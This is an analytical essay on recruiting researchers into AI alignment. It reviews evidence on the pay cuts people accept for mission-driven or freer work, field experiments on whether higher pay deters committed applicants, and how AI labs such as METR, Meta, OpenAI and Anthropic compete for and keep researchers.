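A funder could also pay famous researchers directly. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) proposes paying Fields medallists and people of similar standing about $5 million each to work on alignment for a year. They would hold a prestigious fellowship and be paid regardless of results. A two-week retreat might come first, so they could see whether the subject interested them. Colbourn approached several people and organisations privately before publishing the idea, but none took it on.

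Colbourn argues that people who say money does not motivate them may never have considered what they could do with a very large sum, such as founding an institute in their own subject. Alignment is a young field, so a newcomer has less to learn before contributing. One person's discovery might also make a large difference, whereas a new source of clean energy would still need many people to build it. A funder could test large offers cheaply, since an offer that a mathematician refuses costs almost nothing.

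Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first alignment organisations, makes the best-known objection. He argues that mathematicians earn their reputations in a field where others can quickly check their results. They may do worse where nobody can, and a funder could not tell whether their work was any good. Under the Roy model, the best mathematician is also not necessarily the person with the greatest advantage in alignment. The same $5 million would employ 25 researchers for a year at $200,000 each. Colbourn also acknowledges a significant risk that newcomers would make AI systems more capable instead of safer.

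It is unclear whether money would persuade such people to work on alignment. On LessWrong in 2022, an anonymous user called P. drafted an email asking Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, to do so. P. quoted Yudkowsky as saying that advisers had always told his institute that nobody can pay people like Tao to work on problems that do not interest them. Others pointed out that Abhinav Kumar had left an associate professorship at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and that the Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. But Colbourn notes that the medallists at Huawei stayed close to their earlier research, so Huawei had not paid them to change subject.

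The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did switch to alignment work, for far less than $5 million. According to a commenter in the same discussion, Aaronson had said that $500,000 would be enough for him to take a year's leave to work on alignment. He joined OpenAI for a year in 2022, after readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on the problem and an OpenAI researcher made him an offer. He already knew the arguments about AI risk well, so part of what he needed may have been a serious invitation.

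Tao has since moved towards AI too, but to work on a problem close to mathematics. UCLA reports that his team has a seed grant to build an AI research partner for mathematicians and is one of eight teams competing for $10 million to set up a laboratory.

The clearest recent case is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he considers it the most important issue of our time. Neither the medal nor a salary offer seems to have started the change. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that he had already moved away from number theory, written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, and stopped accepting graduate students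 who were not engaging with AI. He took leave from Toronto instead of resigning, which made the move easier to reverse. In September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, where he will be scientific director (Be Giant, *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*).

Tsimerman and Aaronson were each concerned about AI or familiar with the arguments before anyone hired them. A $5 million offer would probably pay people like them far more than they need. The offer would matter most for mathematicians with no interest in the subject, and nobody has shown that money can get them to do good work on it.

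Progress in AI may be making mathematicians easier to recruit, because it makes a career in pure mathematics less certain, but it has also angered many of them. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration in September 2026 about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. Some of them might turn down a job at an AI company but accept a fellowship at a university or an independent institute.

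## How much pay people give up for work they believe in

An employer may be able to hire people already concerned about AI, as Scott Aaronson and Jacob Tsimerman were, for less than their best offer elsewhere. How much less depends on their mission motivation, the pay they would give up because a job serves an aim they care about. Measuring it exactly would mean offering someone two jobs that differed only in whether they served that aim, and seeing how large a pay cut the person would take for the one that did.

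Belief in the work is only one reason people accept lower pay. Researchers also give up pay to choose their own projects, publish their results, work for a famous employer or work shorter hours, and they can want any of these without caring what the work achieves.

Suppose a programmer earns $200,000 at a software company. She would do similar work for $180,000 at a laboratory that let her choose her projects and publish, and for $150,000 at an alignment institute that gave her the same freedom. She would give up $50,000 to join the institute, $20,000 of it for the freedom and only $30,000 for the mission. If the software company offered the same freedom at her old salary, the institute would have to pay her about $170,000.

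How much pay people give up also depends on whether they want to do the work themselves or only want it done. Someone who only wants it done has little reason to give up $30,000 for a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise fill. So when there are plenty of qualified applicants, even someone who cares a great deal about the goal may reasonably ask for full pay.

### What scientists give up to publish

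Economists know more about how much pay scientists give up for freedom than for a mission. The best-known study, Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), dealt with a problem in simple pay comparisons, which can hide the pay cut because better scientists may choose the firms that let them publish. Suppose a strong biologist could earn $90,000 at a firm that allows publishing or $100,000 at one that does not, and a weaker biologist could earn $70,000 or $80,000. If the strong biologist chooses the firm that allows publishing and the weaker one chooses the other, the firm that allows publishing seems to pay $10,000 more, although each biologist would earn $10,000 less there.

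Stern collected the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received before accepting one, and compared offers made to the same person. Firms that let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered less. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers within each person. The pay gap may also understate how much scientists value being free to publish, because firms that allow it may learn of outside discoveries earlier and share some of the profit with their researchers, which would raise the pay they offer.

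A market discount is an average, and scientists differ widely in how much pay they would give up. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. Some wanted a large premium to give up publishing, while others seemed to regard it as a burden. Their later paper, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), reports a survey of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but more than a third of those most likely to enter industrial research would have given it up for no extra pay.

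Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at leading universities, wanted more money than others did to give up publishing. They also wanted higher salaries even when the job allowed publishing. An employer with a modest budget therefore can't expect to attract the most sought-after candidates just by letting them publish.

How long a scientist will work for less also depends on why they accepted lower pay. Sauermann and Roach point out that someone who values open science for its own sake may stay at the lower salary, but someone who publishes to improve their prospects may want higher pay later or leave. The same is presumably true of low-paid fellowships. If a fellow accepts a small stipend as a route to a well-paid job, that is little evidence of their commitment to the subject.

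### Which doctoral students prefer universities

University research offers more freedom than industry but lower pay, so comparing students who prefer each shows what kind of person accepts lower pay for more freedom. Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed over 400 science and engineering doctoral students for *A taste for science*. They found that students who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing and basic research than those who preferred academia, and more about salary and access to resources.

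Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, followed 854 students at 39 American universities from the first or second year of their doctorates in 2010 to the fourth or fifth year in 2013. They asked how attractive the students found an academic research career, leaving aside whether jobs were available. At the start, 80% found it attractive. Three years later, 55% of all the students still did and 25% no longer did. The table compares these two groups by the share who rated each item as important or interesting.

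| | Stayed interested, 2010 | Stayed interested, 2013 | Lost interest, 2010 | Lost interest, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 92% | 92% | 87% | 53% |
| Freedom to choose projects | 92% | 88% | 86% | 61% |
| Commercialising research | 42% | 38% | 44% | 55% |
| Salary | 79% | 80% | 78% | 80% |

Students who lost interest in academic careers had come to care less about what universities offer, but not more about money. They were not clearly more pessimistic about academic jobs either. Their estimates of the chance of a faculty post fell from 49% to 29%, similar to the fall from 49% to 34% among students who stayed interested. If these answers are a fair guide, paying academics somewhat more would not have won back many of the students who lost interest.

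Roach and Sauermann warn that the direction of cause is unclear. A student who has decided to join a company may then conclude that freedom never mattered much. The salary question was also too crude to show much difference between groups, since four-fifths of each group called salary important. That may be why this survey, unlike the 2010 one, did not find that money mattered more to students who preferred industry.

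Only 15% of computer science students lost interest in academia, compared with 24% to 30% of students in the other fields surveyed. But the computer science students answered before AI companies began competing hard for people like them, so the results might be different today.

Surveys often measure the desire for freedom and the desire to contribute to society together. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* reports that scientists and engineers in industry with a strong "taste for science", meaning that they are motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contribution to society, produce more novel and influential patents. Employers who attract them may therefore get more inventive work as well as a lower wage bill, but the combined measure cannot show whether the desire to contribute to society accounts for any of the difference in patents.

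### Lower pay for a good cause

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether people accept less pay from an employer that does good by varying what applicants knew about the employer and keeping the job the same. The experiments ran on two websites where people bid for short jobs.

Burbano posed as a firm on Amazon Mechanical Turk that needed people to interpret images. Some of the 434 workers read a message about the firm's charitable giving. All then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, they would accept for a minute's work. A random draw set the payment, and only workers willing to accept that amount could do the task, so nobody gained by overstating their price. Workers who read the message asked for 14.0 cents on average and the others for 15.8, a difference of about 12% that was only marginally significant. Among workers who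 didn't read the message, those with perfect approval ratings asked for about 7 cents more than the rest. The message removed most of that premium.

In Burbano's study, a real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, a site for freelancers. Of the 79 bidders, those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, and the others bid $131. This $58 gap, or 44%, is partly the result of a few very high bids. When Burbano left out the extreme bids, the gap fell to about $30, which is still large for one short message.

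Neither experiment measures mission motivation very well. Typing data into a spreadsheet serves no cause, and the workers may have accepted less pay out of self-interest. On Mechanical Turk, those who took the charity programme as a sign that the firm would treat them well asked for about 4 cents less than those who did not. When Burbano analysed both explanations together, she found no clear connection between workers' prices and whether the programme made them feel good. An experiment by Frank and Smith that Burbano describes comes closer, because it varied the employer's purpose. Workers on the same website accepted lower pay from a more socially useful charity than from a less useful one.

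People may behave differently when a career is at stake. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (*The Sustainability Wage Gap*, 2026) used records of the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate the environmental sustainability of 95 sectors, then compared workers in the top fifth of sectors with similar workers in the same detailed occupation in other sectors. The main results cover men because the study measures ability with military test scores, which are systematically available only for men.

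Workers in the most sustainable sectors earned about 8% less. They were better educated and scored higher on the tests, so low ability does not explain the gap. Among people who moved between the two kinds of sector, the gap was about 5%. Krueger and colleagues' estimates range from 5% to 10%, a quarter to two-fifths of the gap they find for Swedish teachers and social workers.

Krueger and colleagues found that workers in sustainable sectors did not have shorter hours to compensate for their lower pay, and that their pay did not later grow fast enough to make up the difference. The gap also appeared within industries, where workers at the firms with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than others. When bad news damaged a firm's reputation for responsibility, its wages were higher that year.

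This is good evidence that some Swedes accept a modest pay cut for a cleaner employer. But polluting industries may also pay more because they are more profitable and share the profits with their staff, as Swedish banks seem to. The comparison within industries makes that less likely to be the full explanation, though firms with good environmental ratings may differ from their competitors in other ways too.

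How far below the market rate an employer can pay depends on how many posts it has to fill, as well as on how much people value the work. Suppose 40 researchers in a field of 1,000 would take a 30% pay cut to work on a cause, another 60 would take a 10% cut, and the rest would take none. An organisation with 40 posts can fill them all at 30% below the market rate. With 100 posts it can pay only 10% below, and with 150 it has to pay the market rate. The early members of a small field may therefore have accepted pay that would not attract the next hundred people. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* makes the related point that workers can strongly value something about a job without having to give up pay for it.

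### Whether higher pay drives away the committed

Some employers fear that a high salary would attract people who only want the money. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) is the usual theoretical starting point. In their model, an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, so it pays a bonus when a project succeeds. A worker who shares the employer's aim also values the success itself.

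In a simplified version, success is worth $100,000 to the employer, and a reward of $100,000 would be just enough to make the worker try hard enough to guarantee it:

chance of success = (bonus + value the worker puts on success) ÷ $100,000

The employer's expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by what is left of the $100,000 after the bonus. That gain is largest when

bonus = ($100,000 − value the worker puts on success) ÷ 2

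If a worker does not care about the organisation's aim, the employer's best bonus is $50,000, which gives a 50% chance of success and an expected gain to the employer of $25,000. If the worker values success at $40,000, the best bonus falls to $30,000, the chance of success rises to 70% and the employer's expected gain rises to $49,000. This advantage disappears if the worker moves to an organisation with a different aim, so Besley and Ghatak emphasise matching people to organisations that share their aims.

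The model does not imply that good pay deters committed people. Low pay does deter people who don't share the aim, because they can earn more elsewhere, and an employer could read this as a reason to pay badly. But higher pay may simply add applicants who care less, and an employer who can recognise the committed ones can still hire them. Interviewing would not solve the problem if higher pay stopped committed people from applying.

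To see how much depends on interviewing, suppose a job paying $100,000 attracts 20 applicants, 16 of them committed, and the same job paying $130,000 attracts 50 applicants, 18 of them committed. The employer hires ten people at random from those its interviewers judge to be committed.

| Accuracy of the interviewers | Committed people among ten recruits at $100,000 | Committed people among ten recruits at $130,000 |
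|---|---|---|
| No interviews | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Right about 80% of applicants | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| Right about 95% of applicants | 9.9 | 9.1 |

Low pay produces a more committed group in every row, but the difference is small when the interviewers are good. The higher salary also gives the employer more applicants to choose from, and probably more capable ones.

Three field experiments tested this on real jobs. In Mexico, *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) found no sign that the higher of two randomly assigned salaries reduced applicants' motivation. The higher salary attracted people with higher IQs, more suitable personalities and a stronger inclination towards public-sector work. It also helped to fill posts in the municipalities with the worst conditions, which candidates were otherwise much more likely to refuse. The study measured these traits during the recruitment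 exams, when applicants for a better-paid post had more reason to present themselves as public-spirited, and this could have hidden some loss of motivation. The results cover who applied and who accepted, but not how well the recruits later worked.

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues tested whether advertising career prospects attracts people who care less about others. The Zambian government was recruiting for a new community health job, and the researchers had some posters emphasise serving the community and others a career in the health service. Everyone hired did the same job on the same terms, so later differences in performance came from who had applied and been chosen. The career posters attracted applicants who cared less about others on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented. The additional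 talented applicants cared as much as those the community posters attracted, and they were the ones recruiters hired. They did more work than the people hired through the community posters, more people used the clinics, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%.

Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) found the opposite problem in Uganda, where the job was also new and villagers could not be sure what it involved. Deserranno varied what they heard about the likely earnings. Higher expected earnings brought more applicants and made it easier to fill posts. But people also took them as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and those who most wanted to help others were less likely to apply. Those people stayed longest and performed best once hired.

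The results conflict less than they seem to. In both Zambia and Uganda, emphasising personal gain attracted applicants who were, on average, less devoted to the community. In Zambia this did little harm because the recruiters picked talented people, and the talented applicants were no less caring. In Uganda it discouraged the most caring people from applying. Applicants in Mexico probably had less need to guess from the salary what a government job would be like, and the exams helped recruiters tell candidates apart.

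The Zambian experiment is weaker evidence about pay than about careers, because its posters did not offer different salaries. People may see ambition for promotion as more compatible with public service than a wish for more money now. Still, none of the three studies supports the claim that good pay always drives out commitment. The Ugandan result suggests that the danger is greatest when applicants know little about a job and use its pay to judge its purpose.

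### What this means for technical graduates

Village health workers and municipal officials differ from machine-learning researchers in ways that affect how much pay people give up and the risk of driving them away. The salaries in the Mexican experiment were a third apart, and the Swedish gap is 5% to 10%, but the gap between a research institute and a company competing for the same graduate can be much wider.

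The percentage of salary that people give up for a cause at ordinary pay does not necessarily apply at high pay. Suppose someone on $50,000 would give up 8%, or $4,000, to work for a cause. If they value proportional changes in income equally, they would also accept $460,000 instead of $500,000. But an extra dollar may matter less to a well-paid person than this assumes. With the degree of risk aversion that Philippon and Reshef use for finance, and the same attachment to the cause, this person would accept about $267,000, a cut of nearly half. Both calculations fit the same behaviour at $50,000, so evidence from ordinary jobs cannot show whether an alignment institute could hire someone away from a $500,000 offer for $300,000.

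Elite graduates may also be better able to act on their motives, since someone with savings and an easy return to a well-paid job risks little by spending two years on poorly paid research. But Sauermann and Roach's most confident candidates wanted more money as well as more freedom. Burbano's best-rated workers did give up most of their premium, but it amounted to only a few cents.

Commitment is also harder to judge in research than in health work. An applicant who has read the right essays can sound convincingly concerned about AI, and a researcher's contribution is much harder to measure than the number of visits a health worker makes. Recruiters may learn more from what people did before the work was paid, such as writing papers or joining unpaid projects, though this favours those who could afford to work for nothing.

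Matching is also more complicated when people share an aim but disagree about how to serve it. Two researchers may be equally worried about AI, but one thinks a frontier lab is the best place to make it safe and the other refuses to work for one. The first may join a lab out of conviction and also earn a high salary, so an outsider cannot infer from the salary that money was the reason. The second may accept a large pay cut to stay outside.

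Much like the Ugandan villagers, students who have just heard of alignment research know little about the work and may judge it by the stipend. A very low stipend could suggest that nobody takes the subject seriously, and a very high one could suggest that it is another route to a technology job. People who have followed the field for years know more about it, so pay probably affects their view of a post less.

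A funder could find out by copying the Mexican design and advertising the same fellowship at two stipends, assigned at random to different universities. Comparing the applicants' records would be cheap and quick. Comparing what recruits worked on several years later would take many more recruits than a programme with a few dozen places a year can supply, unless several funders ran the experiment together.

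## How AI companies compete for researchers

Alignment institutes and frontier labs often want to hire the same people, and the labs can offer shares as well as a salary. For most researchers, the salaries differ less than news about AI pay suggests.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests how dangerous AI models might be. On its job board, METR (2026) advertises a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff and says it may pay exceptional researchers much more. In *Careers*, METR calls its base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. If so, ordinary researchers at those labs earn base salaries in roughly the same range, and the main difference in pay is shares, which a non-profit cannot issue.

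A few people earn far more. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some top OpenAI researchers can make over $10 million a year. Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* how Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

Governments pay much less than AI companies. AISI, the British institute, advertised technical posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of a federal agency, and federal rules cap ordinary salaries there at just under $200,000.

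| Employer and post | Pay | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| American university, doctoral student on the NSF fellowship | $37,000 a year | 2026 stipend |
| American university, new postdoc at the NIH rate | About $62,000 a year | 2025 stipend |
| AISI, technical posts | £65,000 to £145,000 a year | 2025 advertisements, including allowances |
| CAISI, ordinary federal staff | Up to just under $200,000 a year | Federal pay cap |
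| METR, cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548 to $428,581 a year | 2026 advertisement, base salary |
| METR, technical staff | $285,548 to $503,116 a year | 2026 advertisement, base salary |
| OpenAI, some top researchers | More than $10 million a year | 2025, Nolan |
| Meta, offer to one researcher | $250 million over four years | 2025, Sanders and Schneier |

METR's lowest advertised salary is nearly 50% higher than the top of either government pay scale. A government institute that wants experienced researchers therefore has to find people willing to take a large pay cut to do the work.

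### A non-profit with more money than researchers

METR still finds it hard to hire. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded the organisation, would like a team many times larger than its present 35 people. She considers the shortage of researchers a bigger obstacle than money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. METR's *Updates* supports this, reporting that the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is enough to pay 35 people the top advertised salary for four years.

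METR has tried paying more. In 2025 it advertised research posts at $158,000 to $276,000 and senior ones at $276,000 to $420,000. Later that year, it advertised a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* post at $250,000 to $450,000 and promised a $21,000 bonus for referring a recruit. The top salary is now a fifth higher than $420,000. But the companies METR competes with were also spending heavily on researchers, so its pay may not have risen relative to theirs.

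Safety organisations are mainly short of experienced people. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to alignment research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. It concluded that these organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, which makes them extremely selective and keeps promising candidates out.

Higher pay cannot quickly increase the number of senior researchers. METR adds to the alignment field if it hires an engineer who was making models more capable, but not if it hires a specialist from another alignment team.

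### Why one researcher can be worth so much to a company

Sanders and Schneier put the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025, an average of $95 billion each. A researcher whose ideas make that spending 1% more productive is worth $950 million a year to the average company. The $250 million offer comes to $62.5 million a year, which the recruit would cover by making the spending about 0.07% more productive.

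Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's trader similarly earned more than a surgeon because the trader's judgement applied to a very large sum. Alignment research may be worth a great deal to society, but an institute without a large budget for a researcher to make more productive cannot recover a $250 million pay package from the results.

Sanders and Schneier think the companies are mistaken to pay such sums. They argue that teams produce the most important science, and cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations had consistently more impact. This is a good argument about how to advance science, but a company may have other aims. Hiring a rival's best researcher can benefit a company just by delaying the rival, even though it does nothing for science as a whole.

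### What Meta's offers achieved

The clearest test of very large sums began in June 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was reportedly offering researchers at other companies signing bonuses of $100 million. Burleigh (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* that at least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that many of his staff had turned the offers down and that some would not even talk to Zuckerberg. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that none of his best people had accepted.

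Nobody outside Meta can work out what share of people accepted its offers, because the number of offers is not public and Amodei and Altman both had reason to play down their losses. The size of the offers is also uncertain, because a reported figure may include bonuses that the recruit never earns.

Andrew Tulloch's case shows both problems. He worked at Meta for 11 years before joining OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founding Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In 2025 he turned down a Meta package that could have been worth $1.5 billion, but only with the highest bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's shares. He returned to Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story.

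Andrew Tulloch announced that he was leaving Meta in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and that his exact reasons for leaving are unclear. His initial refusal to join Meta might suggest that money could not move him, and his later arrival might suggest that it could, but we can't tell which without knowing the final terms. He also had old ties to Meta that another recruit would not have.

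Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of Meta's most prized hires had left by the summer of 2026, some for OpenAI. Meta's offers seem to have been better at attracting people than at keeping them. The company still got some return on its spending, since it has released competitive models in recent months.

At least at first, the offers can't have added many AI researchers overall, because the people Meta wanted already worked for its competitors. As with Uber and Lyft, one employer's raise can draw many workers from its competitors while barely changing the total supply of labor. Large packages may eventually draw more students into AI. But some researchers expect AI systems to take over more of their work, according to Axios, and a student who expects the same has reason to see today's pay as temporary.

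### Why some people refuse any sum

It may seem strange that someone would refuse $100 million from a similar company. The explanation could be simply that extra money matters less to people who are already rich. Take again the worker on $50,000 who would give up 8% of that salary, or $4,000, for a cause, and apply the degree of risk aversion that Philippon and Reshef use for finance. In that model, the benefit of an income is −1 divided by the income, so the value of the cause to this worker is

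1 ÷ $46,000 − 1 ÷ $50,000 = 1 ÷ $575,000

Someone who earns W can gain at most 1 ÷ W in utility from a raise of any size. If W is above $575,000, that is less than the value of the cause to a person with this attachment, so they would turn down any offer to leave, however high the pay.

The result depends on how quickly extra money is assumed to lose its value to someone as their income rises. If people instead value equal percentage raises equally at any income, the same person would leave for a raise of about 9%. Someone who wants money for a purpose, such as founding an institute or giving it away, may also keep valuing extra millions. The example shows only that people can refuse enormous sums without extraordinary devotion, since modest devotion and a high existing salary may be enough.

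AI companies have responded differently to rivals' offers to their staff. OpenAI reportedly offered staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra shares to stop them joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. It sets each recruit's pay by level and does not negotiate.

Amodei defends Anthropic's fixed pay scale as fair, and it also saves money. If 100 people share a level and Anthropic matched an offer worth an extra $20 million to one of them, it would have to give the other 99 the same raise to keep its rule, at a total cost of $2 billion. Under individual bargaining, it would pay only the person with the offer, but others would then have a reason to seek offers of their own. The fixed scale lets Anthropic refuse to match offers without insulting anyone, but it also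 loses some people it would have paid more to keep.

### How many people stay

The most quoted retention figures come from the 2025 State of Talent Report by the venture capital firm SignalFire. Anthropic still employed 80% of the people it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

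Nolan reported these figures on 3 June 2025, just before news of Meta's offers spread, so they cannot show how well any company resisted the offers. Burleigh nevertheless presents the figures alongside Amodei's account of the offers as though they did. Later evidence is mainly reports of individual departures, which get attention when the person is famous and are of little use for estimating how often researchers leave.

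The retention gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. The larger gaps could partly reflect how recently each company did its hiring. If two companies each lose 2% of their staff every month, one that did most of its hiring three months ago still has 94% of those recruits, while one that did most of it 20 months ago has 67%. Unless SignalFire allowed for this, a young, fast-growing company will seem to keep its staff better than an older one.

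Google DeepMind also reportedly uses contracts to prevent some researchers from joining a competitor for 6 to 12 months after they leave, while paying their normal salary. This probably raises its retention rate without making researchers happier to work there. It also wastes scarce labour, because researchers bound by these contracts may do no research for up to a year after leaving.

Researchers have continued to move between companies since then. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that two of Google's best-known scientists left in the same week in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead its work on Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left that summer, the fourth co-founder to do so in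 a year, and was rejoining OpenAI within days.

### Mission, shares, computing power and colleagues

Anthropic's staff and admirers credit its commitment to safety for its low turnover. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" first. SignalFire attributes some of the loyalty to other factors, including independence for researchers, flexible work and clear prospects for promotion. Anthropic's models were also popular with programmers, and people like to work on a successful product.

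Shares may explain more than any of these. Burleigh's article puts Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion in August 2025. An employee with $5 million of shares at that valuation would have $50 million if the company's value rose tenfold, but leaving would mean losing any unvested shares. Refusing Meta might then have been financially sensible as well as loyal. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company goes public.

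A stock market listing would help to separate these explanations. If employees stay for their shares rather than for the mission, they should start to leave once they have earned the shares and can sell them. The test would be imperfect, because sudden wealth also frees people to pursue other interests, including a mission they think they can serve better elsewhere.

Computing power matters to researchers whose experiments need thousands of chips, and it gives companies a large advantage over universities. It explains less about moves between companies, since Shazeer and Jumper left Google, which has as much computing power as almost anyone. Axios adds that researchers want influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own approach, which a senior person may get more of at a different lab.

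People often move in groups, which suggests that colleagues matter to them. By early 2025, 20 of the 60 people on Murati's team at Thinking Machines had come from OpenAI. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to found a company. A funder who persuades one respected researcher to enter a field might therefore attract others, and losing one could lead several to leave.

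### Hiring for the mission

High pay can attract people who don't care about an employer's aims. In the summer of 2026 a source told Axios that Amodei was worried about new recruits who came for the money rather than the mission. A year earlier he had said that Meta was trying to buy alignment with a mission and might not be getting the most enthusiastic people.

Many people mocked this complaint. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* quotes some of their replies, along with the engineer Gergely Orosz, who pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab. But the complaint has some support, since in the Ugandan and Zambian experiments, advertising personal gain attracted applicants who were less committed on average.

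Anthropic tries to gauge in interviews how candidates weigh money against safety. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* describes a "culture interview" that every candidate takes. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Interviewers choose from suggested questions, so other applicants remember a gentler version about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process in their time, though anonymous posts by candidates in 2025 mention it.

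One such candidate admitted that they would not be happy to see the shares fall to zero and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. An honest person could easily give that answer, which a dishonest one would know to avoid. The question has also been in the news, and Bloomberg reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews with AI companies. The interview may still put off people who dislike the question or expose those who have never thought about the subject, but a prepared applicant can pass without caring about it.

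Employers can still look at what applicants did for AI safety before anyone paid them, but this evidence becomes harder to find as safety work becomes well paid.

### From universities to companies

Universities lose researchers to companies that pay several times as much. Sanders and Schneier cite a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who used nearly seven million papers to model which AI academics moved to industry. A researcher about five years into their career whose work was among the most cited was 100 times more likely to move in the following year than a researcher ten years in with an average number of citations.

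The ratio is high partly because veterans seldom move. If one in 10,000 veterans left for industry each year, a ratio of 100 would mean that one in 100 young stars did. The actual rates could be higher, but a high ratio alone does not show that a large share of researchers is leaving universities.

As the Roy model predicts, the strongest researchers leave first, because pay rises much more steeply with ability at companies than at universities. Younger people also give up less by leaving, since many have no permanent post. But highly cited researchers are also the most likely to need large amounts of computing power, so the study does not show how many would have stayed for higher pay.

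Sanders and Schneier advise universities not to join the bidding. They would raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs, limit it for star professors, and compete through intellectual freedom and public service. They note that industry jobs that let researchers publish pay roughly 20% less than comparable jobs that do not. A researcher willing to give up 20% of a salary for freedom would choose a $200,000 professorship over a company offer of up to $250,000, but the most sought-after young researchers receive offers far above that.

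A limited budget is better spent on raising the pay of students and postdocs, since a few thousand dollars matter far more to someone earning $37,000 than to someone weighing a seven-figure offer. But higher pay for them does not make up for the loss of supervisors. If a professor who would have trained ten doctoral students leaves for a company, the field has fewer people to train its next generation. Alignment research already lacks senior researchers and could suffer more from this than a larger field would.

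### How many lab employees work on safety

Joining a frontier lab does not mean working on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gives what she calls a rough estimate that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. The estimate does not include an exact share of staff.

Any count of safety staff depends on which work it includes. Filtering harmful requests, protecting a company's computers and studying whether a model is deceiving its makers are all safety work, but only the last is clearly alignment research. A narrow definition misses engineers who spend part of their time on alignment, while a broad one includes people whose main job is to make a product easier to sell.

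If Olson is roughly right, more people at the labs worry about the problem than work on it. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI development might outrun human control. Many of them presumably have the technical skills that alignment teams look for. Signing a letter takes little effort, and some signatories surely prefer their present work, but a funder would struggle to find another group that has as much of the right training and needs as little persuading.

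The number of posts may limit how many researchers at AI labs move into alignment work. Managers decide how many people work on safety, and they could move an engineer to an alignment team without raising anyone's salary. METR has the money for more researchers but cannot find them. Labs already employ researchers and have to choose what they work on, and higher pay for alignment researchers would do little to change that choice.

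### Leaving for reasons other than pay

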